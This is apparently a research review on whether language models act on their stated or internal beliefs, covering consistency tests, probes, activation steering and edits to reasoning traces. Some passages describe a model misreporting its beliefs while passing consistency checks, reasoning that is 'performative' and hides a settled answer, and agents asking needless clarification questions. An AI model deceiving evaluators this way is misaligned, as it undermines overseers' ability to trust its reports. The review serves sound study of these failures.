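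The score also seems to predict success outside these constructed cases. Jia tested six models on naming the files that needed changing in 300 real software issues. A statistical model that used facts such as the repository, the length of the issue and the language model's confidence ranked a random success above a random failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the score for causal state binding raised this to 93.5%. But finding the right file is only the first step in a repair, and in a small follow-up only one of 100 attempted repairs solved the issue.

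### Supplying the correct beliefs

An experimenter can also give the agent the right belief and measure how much its performance improves. Yin, Guo and colleagues did this in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), using a simulated household where a language model coordinates two people, Alice and Bob. The model reads everything that happens, but Alice and Bob know only what they have seen or heard. The hidden state is what each of them believes about where things are. When the model assigns someone to fetch an object, it must name the place where that person thinks the object is, or first tell them where it is.

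The task depends heavily on these beliefs. A simple script that used Alice's and Bob's beliefs completed 42 of 43 households, while one that used the true locations completed 13.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the model could report what Alice and Bob believed, name the right source for a single assignment, and run a whole task with up to 20 decisions. They repeated the second and third tests with the correct beliefs in the prompt.

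| Model | Its own reports of beliefs, share correct | Right source, of 218 | Right source with beliefs supplied | Tasks completed, of 40 | Tasks completed with beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49% | 145 | 218 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 158 | 216 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 179 | 218 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 191 | 218 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 188 | 218 | 37 | 39 |
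| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 183 | 218 | 38 | 40 |

With the beliefs supplied, every model chose the right source almost every time. This is an easy use of a belief, because the answer is an entry in the supplied list. The models chose wrong more often when they had to work from the story. Gemini's reports were 99% correct, yet it chose the wrong source in 30 of 218 cases. In 26 of those, it had reported every belief correctly when asked separately. Gemini could form the beliefs, but did not reliably use them to choose a source until they were supplied.

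The 27B model's main difficulty seems to have been forming beliefs. When Yin and colleagues told it which locations each person had learned about, the accuracy of its reports rose from 63% to 91%. It completed eight more tasks when they gave it the beliefs directly.

The 9B model had a different problem. When given a belief, it picked the right source 216 times out of 218. But in 35 of the 40 tasks, with or without the beliefs, it spent its turns sending people to explore and never assigned anyone to do anything else. Correct beliefs couldn't help in those tasks because the model never acted on them, for example by asking Bob to fetch a cup from where he thinks it is.

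A model may use a supplied belief even if its success rate doesn't change. Claude had already completed 38 of 40 tasks, so it had little room to improve, and its loss of one task could easily be due to chance. Yin and colleagues ran each condition once, so even the 27B model's gain is a rough estimate. They also supplied only correct beliefs, which shows what a model can do with good information but, unlike a swap, doesn't show whether it relies on the beliefs it forms itself.

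The second task, scheduling meetings, shows that a model can use a belief without its success rate improving. The model had to write the cheapest valid timetable from the point of view of each of five people, some of whom had not heard about recent changes. When the 9B model was given the correct beliefs in words, the number of cheapest timetables it wrote barely changed, from 182 to 177 of 335, but the number of valid ones rose from 192 to 237. It apparently used the beliefs to avoid slots that the person knew were blocked, but then failed to find the cheapest remaining option.

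The beliefs in this task also rarely affected which timetable was best. When the models planned directly from the story, the best timetable for the true calendars was also the best from the person's point of view in 466 of 485 cases, so a model that ignored who knew what could score 96%. In the other 19 cases, Gemini found the best timetable from the person's point of view every time, Qwen3.5-27B found it 13 times, Claude and GPT found it 10 times each, and the two smaller Qwen models never found it.

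## What can be learned from reports and actions alone?

Outsiders often can't perform a belief swap. If they can only send a model questions and read its replies, they can't edit its activations, and the company running it may not let them overwrite its reasoning. Yamin and colleagues designed tests for this situation. They describe a case to the model and ask for a probability, then describe the same case in a separate conversation and ask for a decision. They keep the conversations separate so that the report can't influence the decision, since people sometimes choose differently after stating a belief. They can then use the true outcome of each case to check whether the reported probability could be the belief behind the decisions.

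### Two conditions on the report

Let *p* be the model's reported probability that a patient is ill, *a* its action, and θ the truth, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. The first condition is

Pr(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(θ = 1 | *p*)

Once we know the probability of illness a model reports for a patient, learning whether it treats the patient should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports 0.6 for each of 100 patients, and 60 of them are ill, so the report is perfectly calibrated. It treats 50 patients, of whom 45 (90%) are ill, and leaves 50 untreated, of whom 15 (30%) are ill. The treated patients are ill more often even though the report is the same for everyone, so something the report left out influenced the model's decisions.

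For the second condition, let *d*ₐ = u(*a*, 1) − u(*a*, 0), which is how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the share of cases with report *p* in which the model chooses action *a*. Then for any two reports *p* < *p*′,

Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ

As the reported probability of illness rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. A model would fail this condition if it treated 20% of patients at a report of 0.2, 70% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.8. The drop from 70% to 40% breaks the condition if treatment is worth relatively more for the ill, and the rise from 20% to 70% breaks it if treatment is worth relatively less.

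With three actions, the share of a single action may rise and then fall even when nothing is wrong. For example, a model that can refuse to diagnose might do so mostly in the middle of the range, where it is least sure. The condition therefore applies to the weighted sum rather than to each action separately.

Neither condition requires the experimenter to know the model's utilities. Both hold for any agent whose choice probabilities *q* maximise

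Σ *q*ₐ EUₐ − C(*q*)

where EUₐ is the expected utility of an action under the agent's belief, and C is a penalty that allows for some randomness, so the agent may choose the best action often but not always. The patient's details enter this formula only through the belief. Two patients with the same belief therefore present the same decision, whatever the utilities are, and any difference in how the agent handles them is unrelated to which of them is ill. For the second condition, the experimenter searches for any values of *d*ₐ that would make the choices consistent, and records a violation only if there are none.

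The only restriction on the utilities is that they can't depend on the patient's details. Without it, an experimenter could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model likes treating exactly the patients it treats. But the restriction also means a sincere model can fail. If it treats older patients more readily out of caution, and older patients with the same report are more often ill, its actions will help predict illness. Yamin and colleagues note that nobody could distinguish such a preference from a belief by observation, and choose to count it as part of the belief.

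### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on structural heart disease, using hospital records, and on diabetes, using a US health survey. Two further tasks, on fever and colic in children, came from probability models built by a paediatric specialist. Each task had 200 cases. Each language model answered every case five times and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The language models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

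For the first condition, they estimated I(*a*; θ | *p*), the conditional mutual information between the action and the truth given the report. It should be zero, but the estimate was above zero in all 16 combinations of task and model. To measure how large the failures were, they trained one statistical model to predict illness from the report alone and another to predict it from both the report and the action. The prediction gain is the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error.

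| Model | Average prediction gain | 95% interval | Tasks with clearly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, but a 5% gain can reflect a substantial difference between patients. In the example with a calibrated report of 0.6, the squared error from the report alone is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model treats half of these patients, and also knowing its decisions reduces the error by 5%, then about 71% of the treated patients are ill, compared with 49% of the untreated. A doctor would want to know about this difference, but the report is 0.6 for both groups.

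The strength of the evidence for a failure also varies. The interval for the prediction gain lay wholly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. These included all four models on heart disease, where the average gain was 16%, and Llama on diabetes, where it was about 30%. For DeepSeek on colic, adding the action made the predictions slightly worse, although the mutual-information test had shown a clear failure. The five repetitions could explain part of this disagreement. Answers about the same patient share the same outcome, so a method that compares each answer with its nearest neighbours may count this as information in the action. Yamin and colleagues kept each patient's answers together when they tested the predictions, but they don't describe doing so for the mutual-information estimate.

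The second condition, monotonicity, clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, choices were consistent with it but might not have changed between some levels of the report. Only Llama on fever violated it. The same model can also do very well on one test and very badly on the other. On colic, Llama's choices rose with its reports by the widest margin of any combination, but its actions also contained the most information missing from its reports.

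### How a sincere model can fail

A noisy report can break the first condition even if the model always acts on its belief. For example, a model might correctly believe that the probability of illness is 0.8 for half of its patients and 0.2 for the rest, and treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second. When asked for the probability, it might sometimes write 0.5 for patients in either group. Among the patients with a report of 0.5, 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated would be ill, so the action would give a lot of information about whether a patient is ill that the report doesn't.

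Real reports are noisy in this way. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question about the same patient, the reported probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Llama's reports also changed by about 0.22 when the prompt mentioned how its answers would be scored, so some of its poor result may come from the way it reports. Recalibration can't fix this. If it maps different reports to different numbers, patients who had equal reports before still have equal reports afterward, and the action is as informative as before. The method they tried can also merge neighbouring reports, which loses information, and the estimated failure grew in 15 of the 16 combinations.

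Separate conversations also add noise, because a model that reasons before answering may reach a different belief each time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. An experimenter who takes the report from one conversation and the decision from another may be comparing a report of one belief with a decision based on a different one.

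Smolin and Wilder therefore treat the belief as an unobserved number that every answer reflects imperfectly. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. The questions included requests for a probability, a verbal rating and 13 decisions. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social-science experiments. From the answers, they estimated one belief per case and repeated the first test with it. For the most capable models, the remaining link between decision and outcome averaged below 5%, measured on a different scale from the prediction gain. They used the decision being tested to help estimate the belief, which may have made the test easier to pass.

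They also measured how much of this estimated belief they could recover from a single question. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For these models, the report is a good guide to the decisions, but it may not cause them.

### What passing shows

Yamin and colleagues prove that their two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the data to be consistent with a near-rational agent that holds the reported belief. (The proof of sufficiency allows a slightly wider class of penalties C.) So if the data meet both conditions, no further test on the same data could rule out such an agent without assumptions about its utilities. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it.

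A model that always defers passes automatically because its action never varies. The action therefore contains no information about who is ill, and the model's choices never shift in the wrong direction. As with belief swaps, the result is informative only if the decisions depend on the belief.

A model that consistently misreports its beliefs can also pass. Suppose it always reports half of the probability it acts on, and treats patients when its real belief is above 0.5. Each report corresponds to exactly one real belief, so the action adds no information beyond the report, and treatment becomes more common as the report rises. Because the utilities are left open, the experimenter can't distinguish this model from an honest one that treats at any probability above 0.25 because it considers a missed illness three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Poor calibration might suggest misreporting,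 but an honest model can also be poorly calibrated.

An agent that produces its report and its action separately can also pass. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a positive blood test are ill, as are 20 of 100 patients with a negative one. The agent has learned to write 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. Independently, it has learned to treat only after a positive result.

| Blood test | Report | Share treated | Share ill |
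|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 100% | 80% |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0% | 20% |

Everyone with a report of 0.8 gets the same treatment, so knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction, and the first condition holds. The share treated rises with the report, so the second condition holds too. But changing the agent's written 0.8 to 0.2 would not change its decision, because the decision depends only on the blood test.

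The agent passes because both habits use the same evidence. If its treatment habit also depended on a symptom that did not affect its reports, it would fail the first test. The tests therefore check whether one belief could lie behind both the report and the action. They can detect that the two rest on different information, but not that they lack a causal connection. They also cannot measure the effect of the written report, because the report is not in the model's input when it decides.

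*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same four tasks, did put the model's own report into the decision prompt. It then measured how often the model's decisions matched those of a planner using the report and the penalties that best explained the model's choices. Agreement rose from 75% to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, from 73% to 95% for DeepSeek and from 61% to 85% for Llama. The models also deferred less. If the reported number had already governed the decisions, showing it to the model should have changed little. But the change doesn't show that the models had been using some other belief, because seeing an explicit probability also seemed to alter how they weighed deferral against a wrong diagnosis.

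### Fixing the costs

An experimenter who states the loss from each mistake can detect mismatches between report and action in some agents that pass the utility-free tests. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use problems with stated losses and a known true posterior. They compare the expected losses, under that posterior, of the best action, the action that the model's report implies, and the action the model took.

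belief loss = loss(implied action) − loss(best action)

optimisation residual = loss(action taken) − loss(implied action)

The belief loss and the residual add up to the total loss from not choosing the best action. Suppose the model that reports half of its real belief is told that a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment each count as a loss of 1. For a patient whose true probability of illness is 0.8, it reports 0.4 and treats. The report implies no treatment, which has an expected loss of 0.8, while treatment has an expected loss of 0.2. The belief loss is therefore 0.6 and the residual is −0.6. The total loss is zero, so the decision looks perfect, but the negative residual shows that the model acted on something better than what it reported.

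In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 made no costly errors on the simplest problems with medium reasoning, but had large residuals on them without reasoning. When they gave it the probability directly, the model with medium reasoning reliably chose the action that followed from that number, so they attribute most of its medium-reasoning residuals in the original test to a mismatch between report and action. Without reasoning, it chose that action only 87% to 90% of the time, which suggests some difficulty in applying the costs. The separate-routes agent would still look faultless on these measures if both of its habits were good.

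A weaker assumption can also make a test somewhat informative. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) assumes only that a rational agent maximises the expected value of some utility function that increases with its profit. Under that assumption, the models' decisions about accepting contracts were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success.

### Predictions about role-played trust

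Social scientists who use language models to simulate people need a different kind of consistency, between how a model says a group of people would behave and how it behaves when playing members of that group. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared the two in the trust game. The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second player. The second player receives three times that amount and decides how much to return.

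Three models played the first player in the role of 50 invented people who differed in age, politics, personality and other attributes. Before the game, each model ranked the groups within an attribute, such as age, by how trusting they would be, or predicted how many dollars each group would send. Mannekote and colleagues compared the order these answers gave with the order of the average amounts sent in the game. The table gives the median rank correlation over nine attributes, where 1 means the two orders were the same and −1 means one was the reverse of the other.

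| What the model predicted beforehand | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without hearing about the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, after reading the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not reliably improve the predictions of trust, and the correlation halved for two models. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking about dollars gives more accurate rankings, but it gave the least accurate ones for the smaller Llama. With only 50 people divided among several groups, many of the rankings are probably unstable. An attribute with two values, such as citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

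They also put beliefs into the role-playing prompt. When the prompt included each model's own ranking, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller Llama and from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger one, but fell to about zero for Gemma. They then imposed altered rankings that correlated at 0.80 with the originals. A model would score 1 if it followed the new ranking exactly and about 0.80 if it followed its original ranking exactly. The scores were 0.30 for the larger Llama, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama, so none followed either ranking closely.

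In a longer version of the experiment, the models forecast their own transfers over six rounds against a partner that always returned the same amount ($1, $3 or $5) if it had enough. For most combinations of model and partner, forecasts were less accurate for later rounds.

These beliefs are predictions of the action itself, and a model can predict its behaviour badly without misusing any belief when it acts. A player's transfer should depend on how much they believe the partner will send back. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) studied that belief in human players in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*. They varied the amount that the second player returned and told the first player about the change, which created variation in beliefs that the players had not chosen. They found that beliefs significantly affected the amounts sent.

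Their method assumes that news about the partner affects the transfer only by changing the player's belief. This might not hold for a language model. The same news could change the model's stated belief and its transfer separately, and the method would then wrongly attribute the change in transfer to the belief.

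## What do hidden states and reasoning traces show?

Researchers who can run a model themselves can read its activations, change them while it works, or rewrite part of its reasoning and let it continue. They don't have to infer its beliefs from its choices.

### What a probe can show

If a probe correctly predicts the state of the world in situations outside its training data, the activations contain information about that state. But the probe may have learned to make the prediction itself, for example by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which each word gets a random label. A probe that learns the random labels about as well as the real ones probably got its score by memorising.

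Even when the activations contain the information, the model may not use it. Suppose the activation at one token consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, where *y* is 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is shut. The later layers score the move "go through the door" as 3*x*. A probe can read *y* perfectly, but changing *y* from 1 to 0 has no effect on the score. Real activations have thousands of numbers and include much of what the model has just read, whether or not the next action depends on it.

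Hidden states can also contain the correct information when the model gets the answer wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked out the correct value on 74% of trials where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. In a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and calls the result a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but the two figures measure different things. An AUROC is the chance that a random hazardous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A model could rank every case perfectly and still flag only 45% of the hazards if it raised the alarm only in the clearest cases.

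Experimenters edit a model's activations to test whether it uses the information that a probe reads from them. They can remove the direction that the probe reads, add a vector to the activations (steering), or replace them with activations from another situation (patching). *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) applied such edits to relations between concepts and their broader categories. Probes could recover the relations in all four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the edits gave little control over the words the model predicted.

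A failed edit to a model's activations is hard to interpret because the direction that best separates two states for a probe may not be the one that later layers use. Editing the reasoning text avoids this problem, since the model processes the text in the ordinary way, but it only tests how the model responds to text.

### Separating the gap from ignorance

Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action under its decoded belief. They separate this from the loss that comes from not knowing the true state. For example, suppose an agent's decoded belief gives a probability of 0.8 that a door is open. Going through is worth 1 if the door is open and −1 if it is closed, so its expected value is 0.6. Fetching a key first is worth 0.2 either way. If the agent fetches the key, its belief-action gap is 0.4, whether or not the door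 is open.

EU(go through) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

EU(fetch key) = 0.2

belief-action gap = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

If, before choosing, the agent learned whether the door was open, it would go through an open door and fetch the key for a closed one. That would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 on average.

value of perfect information = 0.84 − 0.6 = 0.24

total regret = 0.84 − 0.2 = 0.64 = 0.4 + 0.24

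The agent could have avoided the loss of 0.4 with the belief it already had. To avoid the other 0.24, it would have needed to know whether the door was open.

### The key-and-door maze

Okcu and colleagues applied this measure to gpt-oss-20b in a 9 × 9 maze. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to collect a key first. At each step the model sees the whole maze and whether it holds the key, reasons in writing, and names one of four directions. The experiment covered 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

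Okcu and colleagues used probes to obtain the agent's belief about its position, the key and the door. They estimated the agent's values with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that make its observed moves most probable. A move worth 1 more than another on this scale is about 2.7 times as likely. They did every calculation twice, once for the move the model named when made to answer without reasoning and once for the move it named after reasoning.

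| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap between beliefs and actions, but the decoded belief became less precise. In new states, the probe's top prediction of the agent's position was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

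However, a less certain belief can shrink the gap without changing what the agent does. If the probability that the door is open drops from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example above, going through is worth only 0.2, the same as fetching the key. The gap falls from 0.4 to zero even though the agent still fetches the key, and the value of perfect information rises from 0.24 to 0.48. The maze results have this pattern. In the new states, the gap fell by 0.117 and the value of perfect information rose by 0.088, so the rise offset about three-quarters of the fall. Over all decisions, it offset about half.

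The inferred values are another weak point. Those fitted before reasoning correctly predicted only 29% of new moves, and those fitted after reasoning predicted 45%, where chance is 25%. The early values are therefore a poor guide to what the agent was trying to achieve. Because Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets separately, the gaps before and after reasoning are also not quite on the same scale.

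The vagueness may also come more from the probe than from the agent, which could see the whole maze. In 15 positions, Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. The probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

An earlier study of the same model in similar mazes supports the same conclusion. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a probe to decode a map of the maze from the model's activations, then calculated the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were more than half of the moves that were mistakes in the true maze. This suggests that some failures came from an inaccurate internal map. But about 87% of the agent's moves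 were optimal in the true maze, more than on the map that supposedly represented its beliefs, so it must have been using information that the probe missed.

### Changes of mind without changes of belief

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling. For 46 decisions, they asked the model six questions after each sentence of reasoning: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open.

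The preferred move changed 682 times in this sample. At least one of the six answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct throughout in 66 of them.

These figures show that the model seldom changed its move because it had corrected one of these six facts. They are weaker evidence that its beliefs had no influence. The facts stay the same while the model reasons, and its answers were already right 83% of the time, so it had little to correct. When the agent can see the maze, the hard part is finding the route, which none of the questions covers. The count also excludes changes in confidence, such as a rise from 60% to 90% in a correct answer.

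The reports contained some information about what the model would do next. Okcu and colleagues used the model's progress and current preferences to predict when it was about to abandon a best move. Adding the reports raised average precision from 0.273 to 0.334.

### Borrowed reasoning and inserted sentences

Changing the reasoning text had a much larger effect. In one experiment, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. They cut off the borrowed reasoning after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and had the model choose a move. At each cutoff, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally ended in, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made for that prompt.

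Okcu and colleagues added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched when it had given the move it was going to make a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above.

The inserted sentence specifies a move, so the model can follow it without using any belief about the maze. The experiment therefore tests whether the model follows inserted text, and even that result may not apply to ordinary reasoning, since agents don't always act on the conclusions they state. A better test would insert a false belief, such as the wrong position for the agent, and leave the model to work out the move.

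The shortest transplants come closer to testing whether written beliefs about the maze affect the action. In half of the decisions, the reasoning didn't mention a possible move until at least 30% of the way through, and the text before the model settles on a move mostly describes the maze. A 10% excerpt must therefore often have described a different situation without naming a move. The model's choice still tended to follow the borrowed text in these short excerpts, which suggests that written beliefs about the maze do affect the action.

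Editing the activations had far less effect. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations at one layer for all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

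Okcu and colleagues chose the 12 tokens because they could read from them how firmly the model preferred one move, and they tried to change that move. Their failure shows that a readable quantity can be hard to control. But none of these edits targeted the agent's belief about its position, the key or the door, so we can't tell from them whether the encoded belief about the maze influences the choice.

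### Amplifying a rival answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, by contrast, activation edits steered the model. In the main task, a model reads a false claim, such as "the capital of France is New York", and then answers a question about the same fact. The "belief" is a representation of one candidate answer, Paris or New York, and the "action" is the answer the model gives after reasoning.

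To detect such a belief, the experimenters copy an activation into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model's continuation is about Paris, they count the activation as encoding Paris. They repeat this across many layers and tokens and compare how often each candidate answer appears. This comparison predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, while counting mentions of each candidate in the written reasoning predicted it in 73%.

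The experimenters intervened by adding an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They added it at every tenth token, from somewhere in the first half of the reasoning until just before the answer. This moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with about half expected from an edit with no systematic effect. The balance can move without changing the answer, but a slightly stronger edit changed the answer in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for random noise and 6.5% for an unrelated activation.

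Some of those changes could have come from the new text the model wrote after the edit. The experimenters therefore repeated the edit and forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word. The answer still changed in 19% of cases, and the reasoning in those cases contained no trace of the edit.

This is good evidence that activations can drive a choice directly, rather than through the text the model writes. It is less clear that they represent a belief about the world. In 64% of the cases where the model resisted the false claim, its activations had strongly encoded the false answer at some point, so the method also detects ideas that the model represents but does not adopt.

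### Why the edits had different effects

| | Maze experiment | Rival-answer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-oss-20b | Mainly Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Choice | One of four moves | One of two competing answers |
| What the edit adds | A direction associated with a move | An activation that encodes the rejected answer |
| Where | The last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far | Every tenth token through at least half of the reasoning |
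| Intended change of choice | 3.6% | 28%, or 19% with the text fixed |
| Control | 3.6% | 4.6% to 6.5% |

The results are closer than the figures 3.6% and 85% make them look. The 85% counts shifts in preference, not changed answers. When the maze experimenters replaced the whole state of the 12 tokens, they also got 20.8%, about the same as the 19% in the other experiment with the text fixed.

The edits' limited coverage probably explains some of what remains. The maze edit affected only the end of the reasoning, so the model could still draw on the prompt and most of what it had written. Arghal and colleagues found that patching changed gpt-oss-20b's moves only when they patched all layers at once. Injecting beliefs after Bayesian fine-tuning likewise required changes across many tokens and several layers.

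An edit that fails at one strength may also work at another. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) steered five small models that tended to ask needless questions. For example, a user might tell the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent would ask which draft, although only one fitted. A shift along the direction that predicted asking stopped 12% to 20% of these questions in four of the models. A larger shift along the same direction stopped 72% to 97%.

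The same experiment also examined the models' beliefs about whether the request was ambiguous. Probes could read this belief from the activations, and in four of the models it was usually correct even when the model asked a needless question. Editing the belief had almost no effect. Making the request seem even clearer stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma-2-2B. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that these models correctly represent the request as clear but ask anyway.

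Those two figures are weak evidence because the activations already represented the requests as clear, and making the model more certain of that has little bearing on its decision. The reverse edit is a better test. It made clear requests seem ambiguous in cases where the model had acted, so a model that used the belief should have started asking for clarification. Qwen did so in none of 13 cases and Gemma in 1 of 12. With so few cases, the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%. Zavattari and colleagues call the belief inert in four models, but they tested both directions in only these two. They also made the edit at the last token of the prompt, when the model might already have used the belief to decide.

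Phi-4, the fifth model, asked needless questions much less often than the others. When it did, its activations were much closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous requests, so real uncertainty may have contributed. A developer might therefore need to improve how Phi-4 reads requests, but change how the other models act on their readings.

How directly a belief implies an action seems to matter too. A model with a strong representation of New York can answer the question by naming it, but a model that believes a door is locked, or believes something about an opponent, still has to work out what to do. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested beliefs about opponents in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* Their models played a simple game repeatedly against an opponent with fixed habits and had to work out the best reply. When the experimenters steered the encoded belief towards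 a different kind of opponent, the models' play moved closer to how they played against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, steering gpt-oss-20b's belief about an opponent's card worked no better than chance.

The 70% figure is roughly comparable to the 67% to 85% for rival answers, since both count shifts in the intended direction. Beliefs that require a further calculation can therefore influence the choice, though perhaps less reliably.

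Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that the best reply to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This shows that the models played worse than the available information allowed, but not that they had formed the belief and ignored it. A simple predictor given only the record of the game estimated the opponent's habits almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may have counted the opponent's past moves itself rather than read a belief the model had formed.

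The most likely explanation for these differing results is that encoded beliefs partly influence action. Editing a belief would then reveal more of that influence when the edit covers more of the computation and when the belief is closer to the answer. To test this in the maze, an experimenter could inject a false position throughout the reasoning and compare the model's new move with a planner's.

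### Reasoning after the decision

A written belief can't have produced a choice the model had already made. In the maze, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text also clearly stated the final move. The preference had settled before that statement in all but one of these decisions, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' activations during reasoning. They also had another language model read the reasoning text and judge whether it had reached an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly need recall, the probes could predict the answer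 long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at more similar rates as the reasoning went on.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between those rates, where zero means that the text keeps pace with the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the text can fail to keep pace even on harder questions. Expressions of doubt were informative but not reliable. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout the response, and in 4.5% of steps in its other responses.

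Changing the text tests more directly whether late reasoning matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which a model's answer becomes stable. In gpt-oss-20b, that sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task, and in a Gemma model only 13% to 23%. They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on hard mathematics problems.

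| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged after edits before the boundary | Answer unchanged after edits beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That claim is too strong for the heavier edits, which changed 28% of the answers even though they left the earlier reasoning intact. The sentence inserted into the maze agent's reasoning also overturned most of its firmest preferences. Different text can therefore change a settled preference, meaning one that the model's own further reasoning leaves unchanged.

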